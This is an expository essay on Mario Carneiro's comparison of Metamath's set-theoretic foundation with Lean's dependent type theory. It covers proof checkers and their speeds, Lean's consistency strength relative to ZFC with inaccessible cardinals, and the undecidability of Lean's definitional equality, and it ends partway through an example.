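# Mario Carneiro on set theory and dependent type theory as foundations for machine-checked mathematics

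## Metamath, Lean and how each checks a proof

Mario Carneiro is a logician and programmer who works on proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Since 2013 he has worked on several, chiefly Metamath and Lean, both of which he has helped to maintain. Metamath's main library builds mathematics on set theory, the usual textbook foundation, while Lean uses dependent type theory, which looks more like a programming language. A theorem that either system accepts is only as trustworthy as the axioms it rests on and the program that checked its proof, and much of Carneiro's work concerns those axioms or checking programs.

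Carneiro (2021) recounted in *Mathematics in the Computer*, a talk at the University of Maryland, that he was an undergraduate at Ohio State University reading Takeuti and Zaring's *Axiomatic Set Theory* when an internet search led him to Metamath. Its users had already formalized half the book. He began adding some of the missing later material and continued as a hobby while working as an Android developer. Norman Megill, who created Metamath, suggested that he submit a paper to a conference. At another conference he met Leonardo de Moura, the author of Lean, who put him in touch with the logician Jeremy Avigad at Carnegie Mellon University. Carneiro became Avigad's doctoral student. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off part of Lean's core library in 2017 to start Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.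 Carneiro defended his thesis in June 2022, with Hales on the committee. The thesis was about a third system, Metamath Zero, which he had created himself, as Carneiro (2022) announced in *Metamath Zero dissertation defense*. He stayed at Carnegie Mellon as a postdoc and later moved to Sweden, where Chalmers' staff page *Mario Carneiro* lists him as a postdoc in computing science.

### Formal proofs, foundations and checkers

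A formal proof includes every step, down to the axioms and basic rules of logic, even those a journal proof would leave for its readers to fill in. Checking one by hand is so tedious that in practice only computers do it. A system's *foundation* is the formal language, axioms and rules from which it derives its mathematics. The program that reads a finished formal proof and accepts or rejects it is the *checker*, called a "verifier" in Metamath. Lean's built-in checker is called the *kernel*.

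Other software can help find a proof, and it doesn't have to be simple or free of bugs, because the checker examines whatever proof it produces. The reader has to trust only the foundation and the checker. The reader also has to read the theorem's statement carefully, since no checker can determine whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Set theory and type theory, as foundations, both developed in response to a paradox. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Hales describes two remedies that mathematicians proposed within the decade. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms that permit only certain sets to exist. With later additions, these became ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), in which every object is a set. Russell proposed type theory, which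 makes the paradoxical expression a syntax error. Lean uses a modern descendant, dependent type theory, in which every expression has a type and a type may depend on a value, as "list of length *n*" depends on *n*. A proof is also an expression, and its type is the statement it proves.

In ZFC, the claim that *n* is a natural number is the statement *n* ∈ ℕ, meaning that the set *n* belongs to the set ℕ. The statement may be true or false, and anyone who relies on it in an argument has to prove it or assume it. A Lean user instead writes *n* : ℕ, which gives the type of *n*. Users don't prove or deny this, because the kernel works out the type by computation. An expression with a matrix where a natural number belongs is malformed rather than false. A set-theoretic library therefore needs many small proof steps, such as showing that *n* + 1 is again a natural number, while Lean's checker handles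 these by computing types.

### One step in each system

Suppose a proof has already established that 2 divides *N*, and that if 2 divides *N* then 2 divides *N*². Then 2 divides *N*² by *modus ponens*, the rule that ψ follows from φ and "φ implies ψ".

In Metamath this rule is part of the library's text. The language has no built-in logic, and each library, or "database", states its own axioms and rules. Modus ponens appears there in roughly this form:

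> from ⊢ φ and ⊢ ( φ → ψ ), infer ⊢ ψ

The sign ⊢ marks a line as proved, and φ and ψ stand for formulas. A proof that uses the rule must specify the formulas that replace them, here 2 ∥ N for φ and 2 ∥ ( N ↑ 2 ) for ψ, where ∥ means "divides" and ↑ means "to the power". The checker substitutes these into the rule, and its two premises become:

> ⊢ 2 ∥ N
>
> ⊢ ( 2 ∥ N → 2 ∥ ( N ↑ 2 ) )

It then compares the two strings, symbol by symbol, with the lines the proof has already established. If they match, the checker adds ⊢ 2 ∥ ( N ↑ 2 ) to the established lines. Otherwise it rejects the proof. At the end it compares the last line with the theorem's statement in the same way. Apart from a further test that keeps certain variables distinct, this is the whole procedure. The checker has no built-in concept of implication, so replacing → with an unused sign throughout the database would not change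 any result.

Metamath compares formulas as strings, which must match exactly. If a step requires "2 divides 4" and the proof has established "2 divides 2 + 2", the author has to cite the theorem that 2 + 2 = 4 and add steps that replace 2 + 2 with 4 in the formula. Metamath's site presents this as an advantage, since the proofs contain every step and a reader can follow any of them mechanically. The complete specification of the language takes about four pages.

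Lean needs no separate axiom for modus ponens, because a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If *h* is a proof that 2 divides *n*, and *f* is a proof that "2 divides *n*" implies "2 divides *n*²", then applying *f* to *h*, written *f h*, gives a proof that 2 divides *n*².

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own Lean checker, describes how the kernel handles such an expression. The kernel first infers the type of *f* and simplifies it until it has the form of a function type, which gives the type the argument should have, "2 divides *n*". Next it infers the type of *h*. If the two types agree, the kernel gives *f h* the function's result type, with the argument substituted for the function's variable wherever that variable appears. The substitution changes nothing in this example, but it lets the same rule handle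 "for all". For instance, applying a proof that every *n* has some property to the number 10 yields a proof that 10 has it. To check a whole theorem, the kernel infers the type of the proof and compares it with the theorem's statement.

Lean's kernel accepts a proof if its type is *definitionally equal* to the statement being proved, even if the two are written differently. This means that the kernel can establish their equality by unfolding definitions and evaluating functions, without being given a proof that they are equal. For example, a proof that 2 divides 2 + 2 passes where the kernel requires a proof that 2 divides 4. Lean's proofs can therefore leave out steps that Metamath's must spell out, but Lean's checker is larger and does more work. The kernel also needs rules for universes (types whose elements are types) and for inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to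 build their elements.

### Carneiro's comparison of 2021

In the Maryland talk, Carneiro said that Metamath is deliberately as simple as it can be and that writing a verifier for it is "a weekend project". He said Lean had "essentially only one" verifier, because almost nothing except Lean itself could parse Lean's files, though he noted an export format with a few alternative checkers. Compiling set.mm, Metamath's library of ZFC mathematics, was about 1,000 times faster than compiling Mathlib. But Lean had the backing of Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon and a much better user experience, while Metamath's tools were "decentralized and DIY".

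The remark about a weekend seems fair. One of Metamath's checkers, by Raph Levien, is about 300 lines of Python, and over a dozen others exist. Five of them, by different authors in five programming languages, routinely check set.mm, so a false proof would go unnoticed only if bugs in all five let it through. For Lean, the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* counted over 1,000 lines in the core of one Rust checker and over 5,000 with the modules it imports. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a Lean checker is "not an afternoon project", though within reach of a determined amateur.

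Carneiro also gave times for checking the roughly 30,000 proofs then in set.mm. The original program, metamath.exe, took 8 seconds, and a Rust checker named smm took 900 milliseconds. The checker for Metamath Zero, which he designed so that the checker itself could have a machine-checked proof of correctness, took 200 milliseconds. He said this was 10,000 times faster than Lean, but immediately called that "an incredibly unfair comparison for a number of reasons".

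His slide didn't list the reasons, but one is that the two libraries store proofs differently. A Metamath file contains every step of a finished proof, so a checker only has to read them. A Lean file contains a script of *tactics*, commands that tell Lean how to search for or construct the proof. Compiling Mathlib reruns all those scripts and then checks the results. The 200-millisecond run also used a translation of set.mm into a binary format that Carneiro had designed for fast checking. The two ratios are rough. Taken literally, the second implies that Lean takes about 2,000 seconds, and the first then implies 2 seconds for set.mm, which matches the time of neither metamath.exe nor smm.

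### Where the figures stand now

Set.mm has since grown by more than half. In the thread *More than 50.000 theorems in set.mm*, which van der Vekens (2026) began, another contributor corrected the title's count, noting that the library held 47,069 theorems in March 2026 and that the rest of the 50,000 were axioms and definitions. The checkers have kept up with this growth. In *metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp*, Bartlett (2025) ran six of them ten times each on the whole library. The table lists five of his averages beside Carneiro's older figures, which come from a smaller library and a different computer.

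| Checker | Language | April 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath Zero verifier | C | 0.2 s | – |
| smm | Rust | 0.9 s | – |
| metamath-knife | Rust | – | 0.57 s |
| mmj2 | Java | – | 3.1 s |
| metamath.exe | C | 8 s | 3.3 s |
| checkmm.cpp | C++ | – | 5.2 s |
| mmverify.py | Python | – | 14.9 s |

Newcomers still write their own Metamath checkers. In *Question about verifier speed*, Bruder (2025) asked the Metamath mailing list why a home-made checker took 30 seconds to check set.mm. Carneiro replied that this was not unusual for a program written with little attention to memory. Within hours, Bruder cut the time to under 4 seconds by splitting the work across several processor threads.

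Lean has changed more, and "essentially only one" no longer describes it. The switch from Lean 3 to Lean 4 left the new version short of external checkers, separate programs that recheck exported proofs, and in *Lean4Lean* (2024) Carneiro argued that they needed to be brought back. By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for Lean checkers, listed 36 entries, including one written in COBOL. These are not all independent. Several are variants of one another, and according to the Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"*, Carneiro's own entry derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

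Lean Kernel Arena's page *Test "mathlib"* gives times for checking the whole of Mathlib, exported as a 5.9-gigabyte file. Twenty-five entries accept it. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. These runs recheck finished proofs without running the tactic scripts, so they are more comparable to Metamath's timings than Carneiro's 2021 figures were. Nano-lean takes about 110 times as long on Mathlib as metamath-knife takes on set.mm. Mathlib is also a bigger library, with nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count, so per theorem the factor is closer to 17. This estimate is crude because the computers differ, the arena calculates its times from instruction counts, and theorems may be much longer in one library than in the other. The gap between the two Lean checkers is more informative, because they check the same file in the same foundation.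 Nano-lean is 32 times faster than the official kernel, so a good part of the thousandfold ratio of 2021 may have reflected engineering rather than anything inherent in type theory.

Checking speed matters more than it did in 2021, because AI systems now write formal proofs in bulk. Hales cites Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, compared with 2.5 million lines in all of Mathlib.

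Carneiro's comparison depends little on the difference between sets and types. The same Metamath checkers also verify libraries for intuitionistic logic and for higher-order logic, a simpler form of type theory, so their small size comes from how Metamath represents proofs, not from ZFC. When Ever (2022) asked in the forum thread *new foundations?* whether type theory would replace set theory, Carneiro answered that you can swap a proof assistant's foundation without changing the user's experience at all. He wrote that with a suitable translation layer, it could turn out that "you were doing set theory all along".

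Carneiro recommended Lean for mathematicians partly on practical grounds. In the Maryland talk, he said that he knew of no serious technical obstacle to formalizing any branch of mathematics. He said the bottleneck was a shortage of mathematicians who knew how to do it and cared to, and that a better interface would bring more of them in. He concluded that Metamath and Lean are "near polar opposite designs for a theorem prover".

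## What each foundation can express and prove

Carneiro thought foundations were interchangeable well before his forum remark of 2022. In *Foundational Frameworks*, Friedman (2016) posted an email exchange in which Carneiro wrote "I am a formalist" and described mathematics as a game of symbols that people's imaginations fill with meaning. On this view, any foundation will do if it can reproduce ordinary mathematics and is presumably consistent, such as ZFC, simple type theory or dependent type theory. He rejected "One True Foundation-ism" because he considered the choice a matter of history and opinion. He thought mathematicians should write a theorem in whatever foundation was convenient, and perhaps check later whether it carried over to others.

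Carneiro was "not sure about NF", however. NF (New Foundations) is a set theory by W. V. Quine that allows a set of all sets. The logician Harvey Friedman thought Carneiro was unsure because NF had no known interpretation in ZFC, or in ZFC with some inaccessible cardinals added. As far as he knew, the systems Carneiro did accept all had one. An interpretation translates one theory's theorems into theorems of another, and inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Friedman then asked why ZFC should have a preferred status over NF. He answered that the choice comes down to trust, which depends on philosophical coherence and simplicity, and that standard set theory is much simpler than the proposed alternatives.

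Carneiro conceded part of this. He had not been convinced that NF was consistent, and wrote, "I feel uncomfortable until I see an embedding into a natural extension of ZFC". But he denied that this made ZFC special. He compared foundations to NP-complete problems, computational problems for which a fast method for any one would give fast methods for all the rest. It makes no sense to ask which of them is *the* NP-complete problem, and people pick whichever suits their application. Similarly, he could start from type theory and embed ZFC in that. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, since some foundations are stronger than others, but thought the differences didn't matter for "regular" mathematics.

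The comparison is a better answer to the charge of favoritism than to Friedman's point about simplicity. If two theories can each model the other, either can be the standard for comparison. But a person still has to believe one of them first, and a short list of axioms is easier to examine.

*New Foundations is consistent* describes a project that has since proved NF consistent by building a model of a related theory in Lean and adding a short argument on paper. Lean has a model in an extension of ZFC, so this proof comes close to the reassurance Carneiro wanted.

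### A model of Lean made of sets

Carneiro constructed that model in a master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, which he announced on Lean's forum in *Type theory of Lean* (2019). It assigns a set to every well-typed Lean expression. His 2024 slides for *Lean4Lean* summarize the assignment, which runs roughly as follows:

| In Lean | In the model |
|---|---|
| a type | a set |
| an element of the type | an element of the set |
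| a false proposition | the empty set, ∅ |
| a true proposition | a set with one element, {•} |
| any proof | • |
| a function from A to B | a set-theoretic function from A to B |
| Type 0, Type 1, Type 2, … | the sets below the first, second, third, … inaccessible cardinal |

The rows on propositions follow from two features of Lean. Under *proof irrelevance*, any two proofs of the same statement are definitionally equal, so the set for a proposition can have at most one element. Lean's axiom of choice implies that every proposition is either true or false, so two sets are enough. For example, the statement that 2 divides 4 becomes {•}, with every proof of it becoming •, and the statement that 2 divides 3 becomes ∅.

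In the last row, the model needs more than ZFC. Type 0, the first universe above the propositions, contains ℕ, and whenever it contains A and B, it also contains the type of functions from A to B. It must also contain larger types built with inductive types. For example, a Lean user can define a sequence of types in which the first is ℕ and each later one consists of all the properties that elements of the previous one might have. The user can then form a single type, also in Type 0, whose elements are pairs of a number *n* and an element of the *n*th type in the sequence. The set that models Type 0 must contain everything such constructions produce. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal are enough, because nothing built this way from smaller sets reaches the cardinal. Type 1 has Type 0 as an element, so it needs a second, larger inaccessible.

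Carneiro's soundness theorem connects the model to Lean's rules. If an expression *e* has type α, then the set for *e* is an element of the set for α, provided that enough inaccessibles exist. How many are enough depends on *e*, but the number is always finite. Consistency follows quickly. Lean's proposition "False" becomes ∅, so a proof of it would have to be an element of the empty set. (Carneiro later found a gap in the proof of a supporting result, that an expression has only one type, though he sees another route to soundness.)

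The exact result is that Lean is equiconsistent with ZFC plus an infinite list of axioms:

> at least 1 inaccessible cardinal exists; at least 2 exist; at least 3 exist; and so on for every finite *n*

"Equiconsistent" means that if either theory proves a contradiction, so does the other. People often shorten the list to "infinitely many inaccessibles exist", but that single statement is stronger. A proof is finite and uses only finitely many axioms from the list, so any theorem of the listed theory already follows from ZFC plus *n* inaccessibles for some *n*. The single statement gives all the inaccessibles at once, so adding it to ZFC lets one prove that the listed theory, and therefore Lean, is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, neither the listed theory nor Lean can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

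When Huỳnh (2021) asked about the result in the forum thread *inductive types = set theory?*, Carneiro replied that it was not "philosophically coherent" to doubt one of two equiconsistent theories more than the other. Yet he also said that set theory was "easier to justify". In ZFC, mathematicians must prove that a structure with the desired properties exists before they use it, whereas inductive types in Lean's theory "just... exist, for no clear reason". I take these remarks to be compatible, because the model extends set theory's existing justification to Lean. They also put Carneiro closer to Friedman's position than he was in 2016.

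### How much stronger Lean is than ZFC

The other half of the equiconsistency result interprets set theory in type theory. In Lean, a "set" can be defined as a type A from Type 0 together with a function that assigns a set to each element of A. Such a set is a tree whose branches are its members. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each matches some branch of the other. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that a type theory of this kind, with choice added, can prove all the axioms of ZFC for such trees. Lean therefore proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot do unless it is inconsistent. Taking A from higher universes gives models with more inaccessible cardinals.

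Lean proves more than plain ZFC, including some statements purely about natural numbers. In Huỳnh's thread, Carneiro judged that Lean is stronger, but "not by much", because inaccessible cardinals are among the weaker large cardinals that set theorists study.

Mathlib uses very little of the extra strength. In *Theory of Lean with n universes*, a forum thread that Rute (2024) started, Carneiro confirmed that a proof using *n* universes holds in ZFC with *n* inaccessibles, give or take about one. Participants estimated that Mathlib uses at most four or five universes. Even that is probably more than the mathematics needs. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard recalled a calculation of Carneiro's in which a statement about the empty set needed five universes. Carneiro explained that he had used a naive count, under which "very silly things can bump universes". For instance, the operation that turns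 a type into the type of lists over it belongs to a higher universe than the types it acts on, even if a proof only uses lists of numbers.

A better count would ideally give zero for theorems that mathematicians expect to hold in ZFC. Carneiro sketched an approach that keeps the higher universes but models them with sizes that ZFC can prove to exist. These universes would lack some of the usual types, and a checker would accept only proofs that never needed the missing ones. He described the problem as an open research question. Another participant, François Dorais, worried that the kernel might use higher universes during type checking that don't appear in the proof. Carneiro answered that the count should cover the entire derivation of the proof's type, including those steps. For now, a reader of a Mathlib theorem knows that a few inaccessibles are enough but usually has no automatic way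 to confirm that none is needed.

Metamath's set.mm rests on ZFC, but it also includes the optional Tarski–Grothendieck axiom, which places every set inside a set-sized universe and so implies that there is no largest inaccessible. Set.mm is weaker than Lean without this axiom but stronger with it, since it then proves everything on the list above and the stronger single statement too. Metamath tracks which axioms each proof uses, and its contributors try to avoid unnecessary ones, according to a January 2015 message in the thread *Preprint of OT->Metamath conversion paper, thoughts on MM->OT conversion*. Lean also has a command that lists a theorem's axioms, but its universes are part of the type theory and don't appear in that list. On his project page for *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro complains that Lean's very strong framework "cannot be 'turned off'".

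### Whether they prove the same theorems

In the 2016 exchange, Friedman said that the choice of foundation was mostly a nonissue, because foundations with interpretations in one another prove the same concrete statements. This needs an extra condition. Adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC gives a theory that is equiconsistent with ZFC, and each theory has an interpretation in the other. But the new theory proves a statement about numbers that we have every reason to think false. This can happen because an interpretation can change what counts as a natural number. In a model of the new theory, the "numbers" include some beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these encodes a supposed proof of a contradiction.

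Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showed that nothing like this happens between Lean and set theory. Their theorem covers second-order arithmetic, the language of statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A sentence in this language has a customary translation into set theory and another into Lean, and the theorem is that either both translations are provable or neither is. One of their examples, slightly reworded, is the twin prime conjecture:

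> for every *a* there is a *b* such that neither *a* + *b* nor *a* + *b* + 2 is a product of two numbers that are both at least 2

If someone proves this in Lean, a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessibles should accept the conjecture too.

The proof uses both models. If ZFC with *n* inaccessibles proves a sentence, then Lean proves that the sentence holds in Werner's model, where the numbers are trees. Bresolin and Mamino match Lean's natural numbers one to one with those trees, and Lean's sets of numbers with the corresponding sets in the model, so that addition and multiplication agree. The sentence therefore also holds for Lean's numbers. They wrote this matching as a Lean 4 proof. For the converse, they use Carneiro's model and a similar matching, which they carried out on paper.

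They state the theorem slightly wrong. They define ZFC∞, their set theory, as ZFC plus the single statement that infinitely many inaccessibles exist. With that definition, the theorem is false if Lean is consistent, because ZFC∞ proves Lean's consistency, a statement of arithmetic that Lean cannot prove. Their argument also assumes that whatever ZFC∞ proves follows from ZFC plus some finite number of inaccessibles. This fails for the single statement but holds for a list of axioms saying, for each *n*, that at least *n* inaccessibles exist. If ZFC∞ is defined with the list instead, the theorem and its proof are correct. Some months earlier, in the thread *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* begun by Rute (2025), James Hanson had given the short argument for arithmetic using the list, with one *n* for each theorem.

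Second-order arithmetic covers a good deal of analysis, since a set of natural numbers can encode a real number or a continuous function, but it cannot express statements about all functions from ℝ to ℝ. Hanson argued in Rute's thread that the two foundations agree much further, on any statement about a structure that both define uniquely up to a unique isomorphism, as long as the statement doesn't mention Lean's choice function.

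The foundations do differ in how they encode objects, though in ways few mathematicians would care about. Set theorists usually define each natural number as the set of smaller ones, which makes 2 ∈ 3 a theorem. In Lean the same formula is malformed. One can state in Lean that ℕ and ℤ are the same type, but one can't refute it, because one can prove two types unequal only if they differ in cardinality.

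### Dirichlet's theorem in both systems

Carneiro had already moved a substantial theorem, Dirichlet's theorem, from set theory to type theory. It states that if *A* and *N* have no common factor, then infinitely many primes leave the same remainder as *A* when divided by *N*. For example, with *A* = 7 and *N* = 10, there are infinitely many primes ending in 7. Carneiro verified the theorem in Metamath, under the name *dirith*, on May 12, 2016, according to *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016).

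In *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2019) used this proof to obtain the theorem in Lean, and the notes to the code, *mm0-lean*, list the steps. First, a program extracted *dirith* and the theorems it depends on from set.mm and translated them into Metamath Zero. The main logical change concerned variables. A Metamath theorem about variables *x* and *y* may also cover the case where they are the same variable, but Metamath Zero always treats them as different, so the program sometimes had to split one theorem into two.

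Next, the program wrote the proofs as Lean files of up to 2,000 theorems each, since Lean "tends to choke on very large files". Another file replaced set.mm's axioms with Lean definitions, so the translated proofs depended on Lean's foundation. At this point Lean had accepted a version of Dirichlet's theorem, but it was about Metamath's numbers, which are particular sets, so nobody working with Lean's ordinary ℕ could use it.

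The last file, which Carneiro wrote by hand, proves that Lean's ℕ and Metamath's ℕ are isomorphic. This follows because the property that characterizes the natural numbers had been proved in both systems. The file then restates the theorem in Lean's own terms as *dirith'*. The proof used very little of Lean's library. Bresolin and Mamino's matching serves the same purpose for every sentence of second-order arithmetic at once. Carneiro had identified the need for such a step years before, in *Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath* (2014). That paper covers a translation in the opposite direction, from type theory to sets, and discusses proving a theorem in its "natural form" and not just in some model.

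Each further concept needs its own isomorphism, so the work grows with the number of concepts translated. In *Import of Metamath theorems into Lean*, Monroe (2021) proposed translating all of set.mm, which then had over 23,000 theorems, for inclusion in Mathlib. Johan Commelin, a Mathlib contributor, objected that this would bring in a second copy of the real numbers, a second definition of a group and so on, none of which would work with the existing ones until somebody connected them by hand. Carneiro thought this sounded "a bit like 'not invented here'" and said a good library should make it possible to prove the isomorphisms. Commelin agreed this was possible but feared a fragmented library in the meantime. Carneiro himself preferred to keep the imported theorems in a separate project.

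### What is convenient to write

None of these results implies that mathematics is equally easy to write in both foundations. In February 2016, Lawrence Paulson, who wrote Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant for set theory, raised a problem with notation. Carneiro (2016) quotes the objection and replies to it in *Theory Inspired by Automated Proving 1*. Paulson wrote that a textbook can use + for both ordinal and cardinal addition (two different operations on infinite numbers) because readers can work out which is meant from the variable names. This isn't possible in a framework without types, because the variables carry no information that the computer could use to choose the right +. Paulson thought that only Mizar had solved the problem, by building an elaborate system of "soft" types on top of set theory.

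Carneiro replied that Metamath deliberately gives each symbol one meaning and uses two techniques to make this workable. The first is to add subscripts, so that ordinal, cardinal and complex addition have different signs. The second is for general theorems, such as those about all groups. The person writing the theorem takes a group as a single object, extracts its addition and represents it with a variable that looks like a plus sign. Carneiro also saw an advantage in having no types. In set.mm the natural numbers are a subset of the complex numbers, so the same + works for both. Lean has a separate addition for each type, so a natural number must be converted before it can be added to a complex one, although Lean usually inserts the conversion automatically.

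Carneiro also questioned whether automation needs types. Lean computes an object's type, while a set-theoretic proof cites a theorem that the object belongs to the right set, and a program could supply those citations automatically. He admitted that Metamath's automation was far less developed than that of Isabelle or Mizar, but saw "no foundational argument against it in principle". He wrote that the only real argument left was the feeling that numbers shouldn't be made of sets, which he considered too vague to answer. He hoped that more translations between systems would support his view.

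I think Carneiro is right about the principle, and Mizar is good evidence for it, but Paulson's complaint was about practice. A Lean user gets overloaded symbols and automatic type inference from the start, whereas someone has to build the equivalent for Metamath. In the 2019 paper on Metamath Zero, Carneiro says a simple system would need "a bit of UI support" to match the larger ones. The support he lists is a type system, a tactic language, unification and inference, which together are a large part of what makes Lean pleasant to use.

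Types also cause difficulties when the mathematics comes from set theory. The usual advice on Lean's forum, which Carneiro endorsed in 2021, is to turn a textbook's sets into types and its subsets into Lean's sets. This works for most algebra and analysis. But the team that proved New Foundations consistent was formalizing an argument about set theory itself, and *New Foundations is consistent* reports that they had to make "many alterations and additions" to fit the proof to Lean's type theory.

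## Definitional equality and the undecidability of Lean's type checking

Metamath and Lean can both prove that 2 + 2 = 4, but they divide the work between proof and checker differently. Set.mm defines 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, and its proof amounts to this chain:

> 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 takes ten steps, because each equals sign has to be justified by a definition or the associativity of addition. Those steps rest on earlier theorems, and Anarcocap-socdem (2021) put the total at 26,323 steps in *Is there a proof for "2+2=4" without passing through the reals?* The total is so large because the 2 in set.mm is a complex number, and the library first has to construct the real and complex numbers out of sets.

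In Lean the whole proof can be the word *rfl*, short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself. The kernel then has to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same thing. Lean defines addition by two rules, *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + succ(*n*) = succ(*a* + *n*), where succ(*n*) is the number after *n*. Applying them gives:

> 2 + 2 = succ(2 + 1) = succ(succ(2 + 0)) = succ(succ(2)) = 4

None of this appears in the proof. In practice the kernel doesn't count upwards like this, because it has fast built-in versions of 15 functions on the natural numbers, including addition. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* give another example, where a tactic proves 2 + 2 = 4 and the proof it produces is one short line, because the kernel does the evaluation.

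Metamath's checker can't carry out a calculation for the author in this way. In the thread *Lean vs other systems*, begun by Kupiainen (2019), Carneiro explained that to prove what a program returns, a Metamath author must supply "roughly one proof step per TM step", where a TM, or Turing machine, is a simple mathematical model of a computer. He nonetheless called it a benefit that Metamath proofs spell out their calculations, and said the system was "still pretty darn fast".

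Lean's *The Type System* points out that having the kernel reconstruct such steps avoids the large overhead of storing complete derivations. But Lean's rules sometimes justify a step that the kernel can't reconstruct.

### Why dependent types need definitional equality

A checker can compare two types symbol by symbol if types never contain computations. But dependent types can contain expressions such as 2 + 2, and a function can return a type. Lean's language reference defines a function called *LengthList*, which takes a number *n* and returns a type whose elements have exactly *n* entries. The kernel has to run this function to decide whether something with two entries belongs to *LengthList* 2.

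Lean handles such cases with a single rule, called conversion:

> if *e* has type A, and A is definitionally equal to B, then *e* has type B

Lean's kernel relies on computation to check types. In *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, a thread begun by Vergo (2025), Carneiro gave the example of an expression whose type is text if a condition holds and a number if it doesn't. The kernel accepts the expression as text if the condition is "true", but rejects it if the condition is the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't compute to "true" and the kernel doesn't search for a proof.

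Users can fill such gaps with propositional equality. If they have proved that A equals B, they can wrap *e* in a conversion that cites the proof, and the result has type B. However, the result is no longer literally *e*, and later proofs have to deal with the wrapper. Carneiro complained in Kupiainen's thread that definitional equality is a "second class" equality that is never strong enough but that users can't ignore. He liked that Metamath has only one equality. Two years later, in Taucher's thread *MetaMath and Lean* (2021), he described equality testing as tactic-like work that Lean does inside its kernel.

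### How the kernel compares two expressions

Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* outlines the procedure. Given two expressions *s* and *t*, the kernel does roughly the following:

1. If *s* and *t* are the same object in memory, or the kernel has already found them equal, it answers yes.
2. If both have the same basic form, such as two functions written out in full, it compares their parts.
3. It simplifies both sides without unfolding any definitions.
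4. If both are proofs, it compares the statements they prove. If the statements are equal, proof irrelevance makes the answer yes.
5. If both apply the same defined function, it compares the arguments, and answers yes if they match. Otherwise it unfolds a definition on one side and continues.
6. When there is nothing left to unfold, it compares the parts once more and tries a few special rules. One of them equates *f* with the function that sends *x* to *f*(*x*).
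7. If all this fails, it answers no.

The order of the steps can greatly affect how long the check takes. If *g* would take centuries to evaluate and the kernel has to compare *g*(2 + 2) with *g*(4), the kernel compares 2 + 2 with 4 at step 5 and finishes at once, whereas a checker that evaluated both sides first would never finish in practice.

Step 5 also involves a choice of which side to unfold. The kernel unfolds the definition that has more layers of other definitions beneath it. If *s* uses "prime" and *t* uses "divides", unfolding "prime" may produce "divides", while unfolding "divides" would only take the two sides further apart. (*Lean4Lean* states this choice the wrong way round. Gabriel Ebner, who wrote one of Lean's external checkers, had described it correctly in a reply to Carneiro (2018), in *lean's type theory*.)

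These choices are heuristics, and Carneiro considers them critical because the worst-case running time is "galactically large". A few lines of Lean can define a function whose values would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and an equality can depend on such a value. He aims only to check proofs people have actually written, in about the time Lean originally took to check them, and doesn't promise this for proofs designed to be slow.

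This makes it harder to write an independent checker. A program could implement every rule of Lean's theory correctly and still get stuck on Mathlib because it unfolds definitions in an unlucky order. According to Carneiro's slides for *Lean4Lean*, his checker uses the same equality heuristics as the official kernel. Metamath checkers don't have this problem.

### The undecidability construction

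No heuristic can make the procedure complete. Carneiro showed this by encoding the halting problem, the question of whether a given Turing machine ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly for every machine. Carneiro's construction, presented in his thesis and again in the slides, depends on how three features of Lean interact.

Lean uses *accessibility* to justify recursive functions. A number is accessible if every number below it is accessible. Nothing is below 0, so 0 is accessible, then so is 1, and so on. In effect, *x* is accessible if no endless descending chain starts at *x*, so a function that calls itself only on smaller inputs must eventually stop.

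Carneiro reverses the order, so that *y* counts as "below" *x* when *y* > *x*. The claim that 0 is accessible then means that the chain 0, 1, 2, 3, … ends, which is false. But a proof by contradiction may begin with a false assumption, and the kernel still has to check what follows. Let *h* be the assumed proof that 0 is accessible.

Lean also lets a function compute a number by recursion on an accessibility proof, though it forbids this for proofs of most propositions. For example, one proof that an even number exists might use 2 and another might use 4. Proof irrelevance makes these proofs equal, so if a function could extract the number, 2 would equal 4. Lean makes an exception for propositions whose definitions allow at most one proof, and accessibility is one of them.

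Recursion on a proof that *x* is accessible can normally advance only when that proof is explicitly built from proofs that everything below *x* is accessible. The assumption *h* doesn't have this form, but one can extract from it the proofs for everything below 0 and use them to build a proof that does. The new proof and *h* prove the same statement, so proof irrelevance makes them definitionally equal, and the recursion can advance. The same method works at every later step.

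Now choose a Turing machine M. For any particular *n*, a computer can determine whether M runs for at least *n* steps, simply by running it. Carneiro defines a function *f* that takes a number *n* and a proof *h* that *n* is accessible:

> *f*(*n*, *h*) = *f*(*n* + 1, *h*′) if M runs for at least *n* steps
>
> *f*(*n*, *h*) = 0 otherwise

Here *h*′ is the proof, extracted from *h*, that *n* + 1 is accessible. If M stops after two steps, then

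> *f*(0, *h*) = *f*(1, *h*′) = *f*(2, *h*″) = *f*(3, *h*‴) = 0

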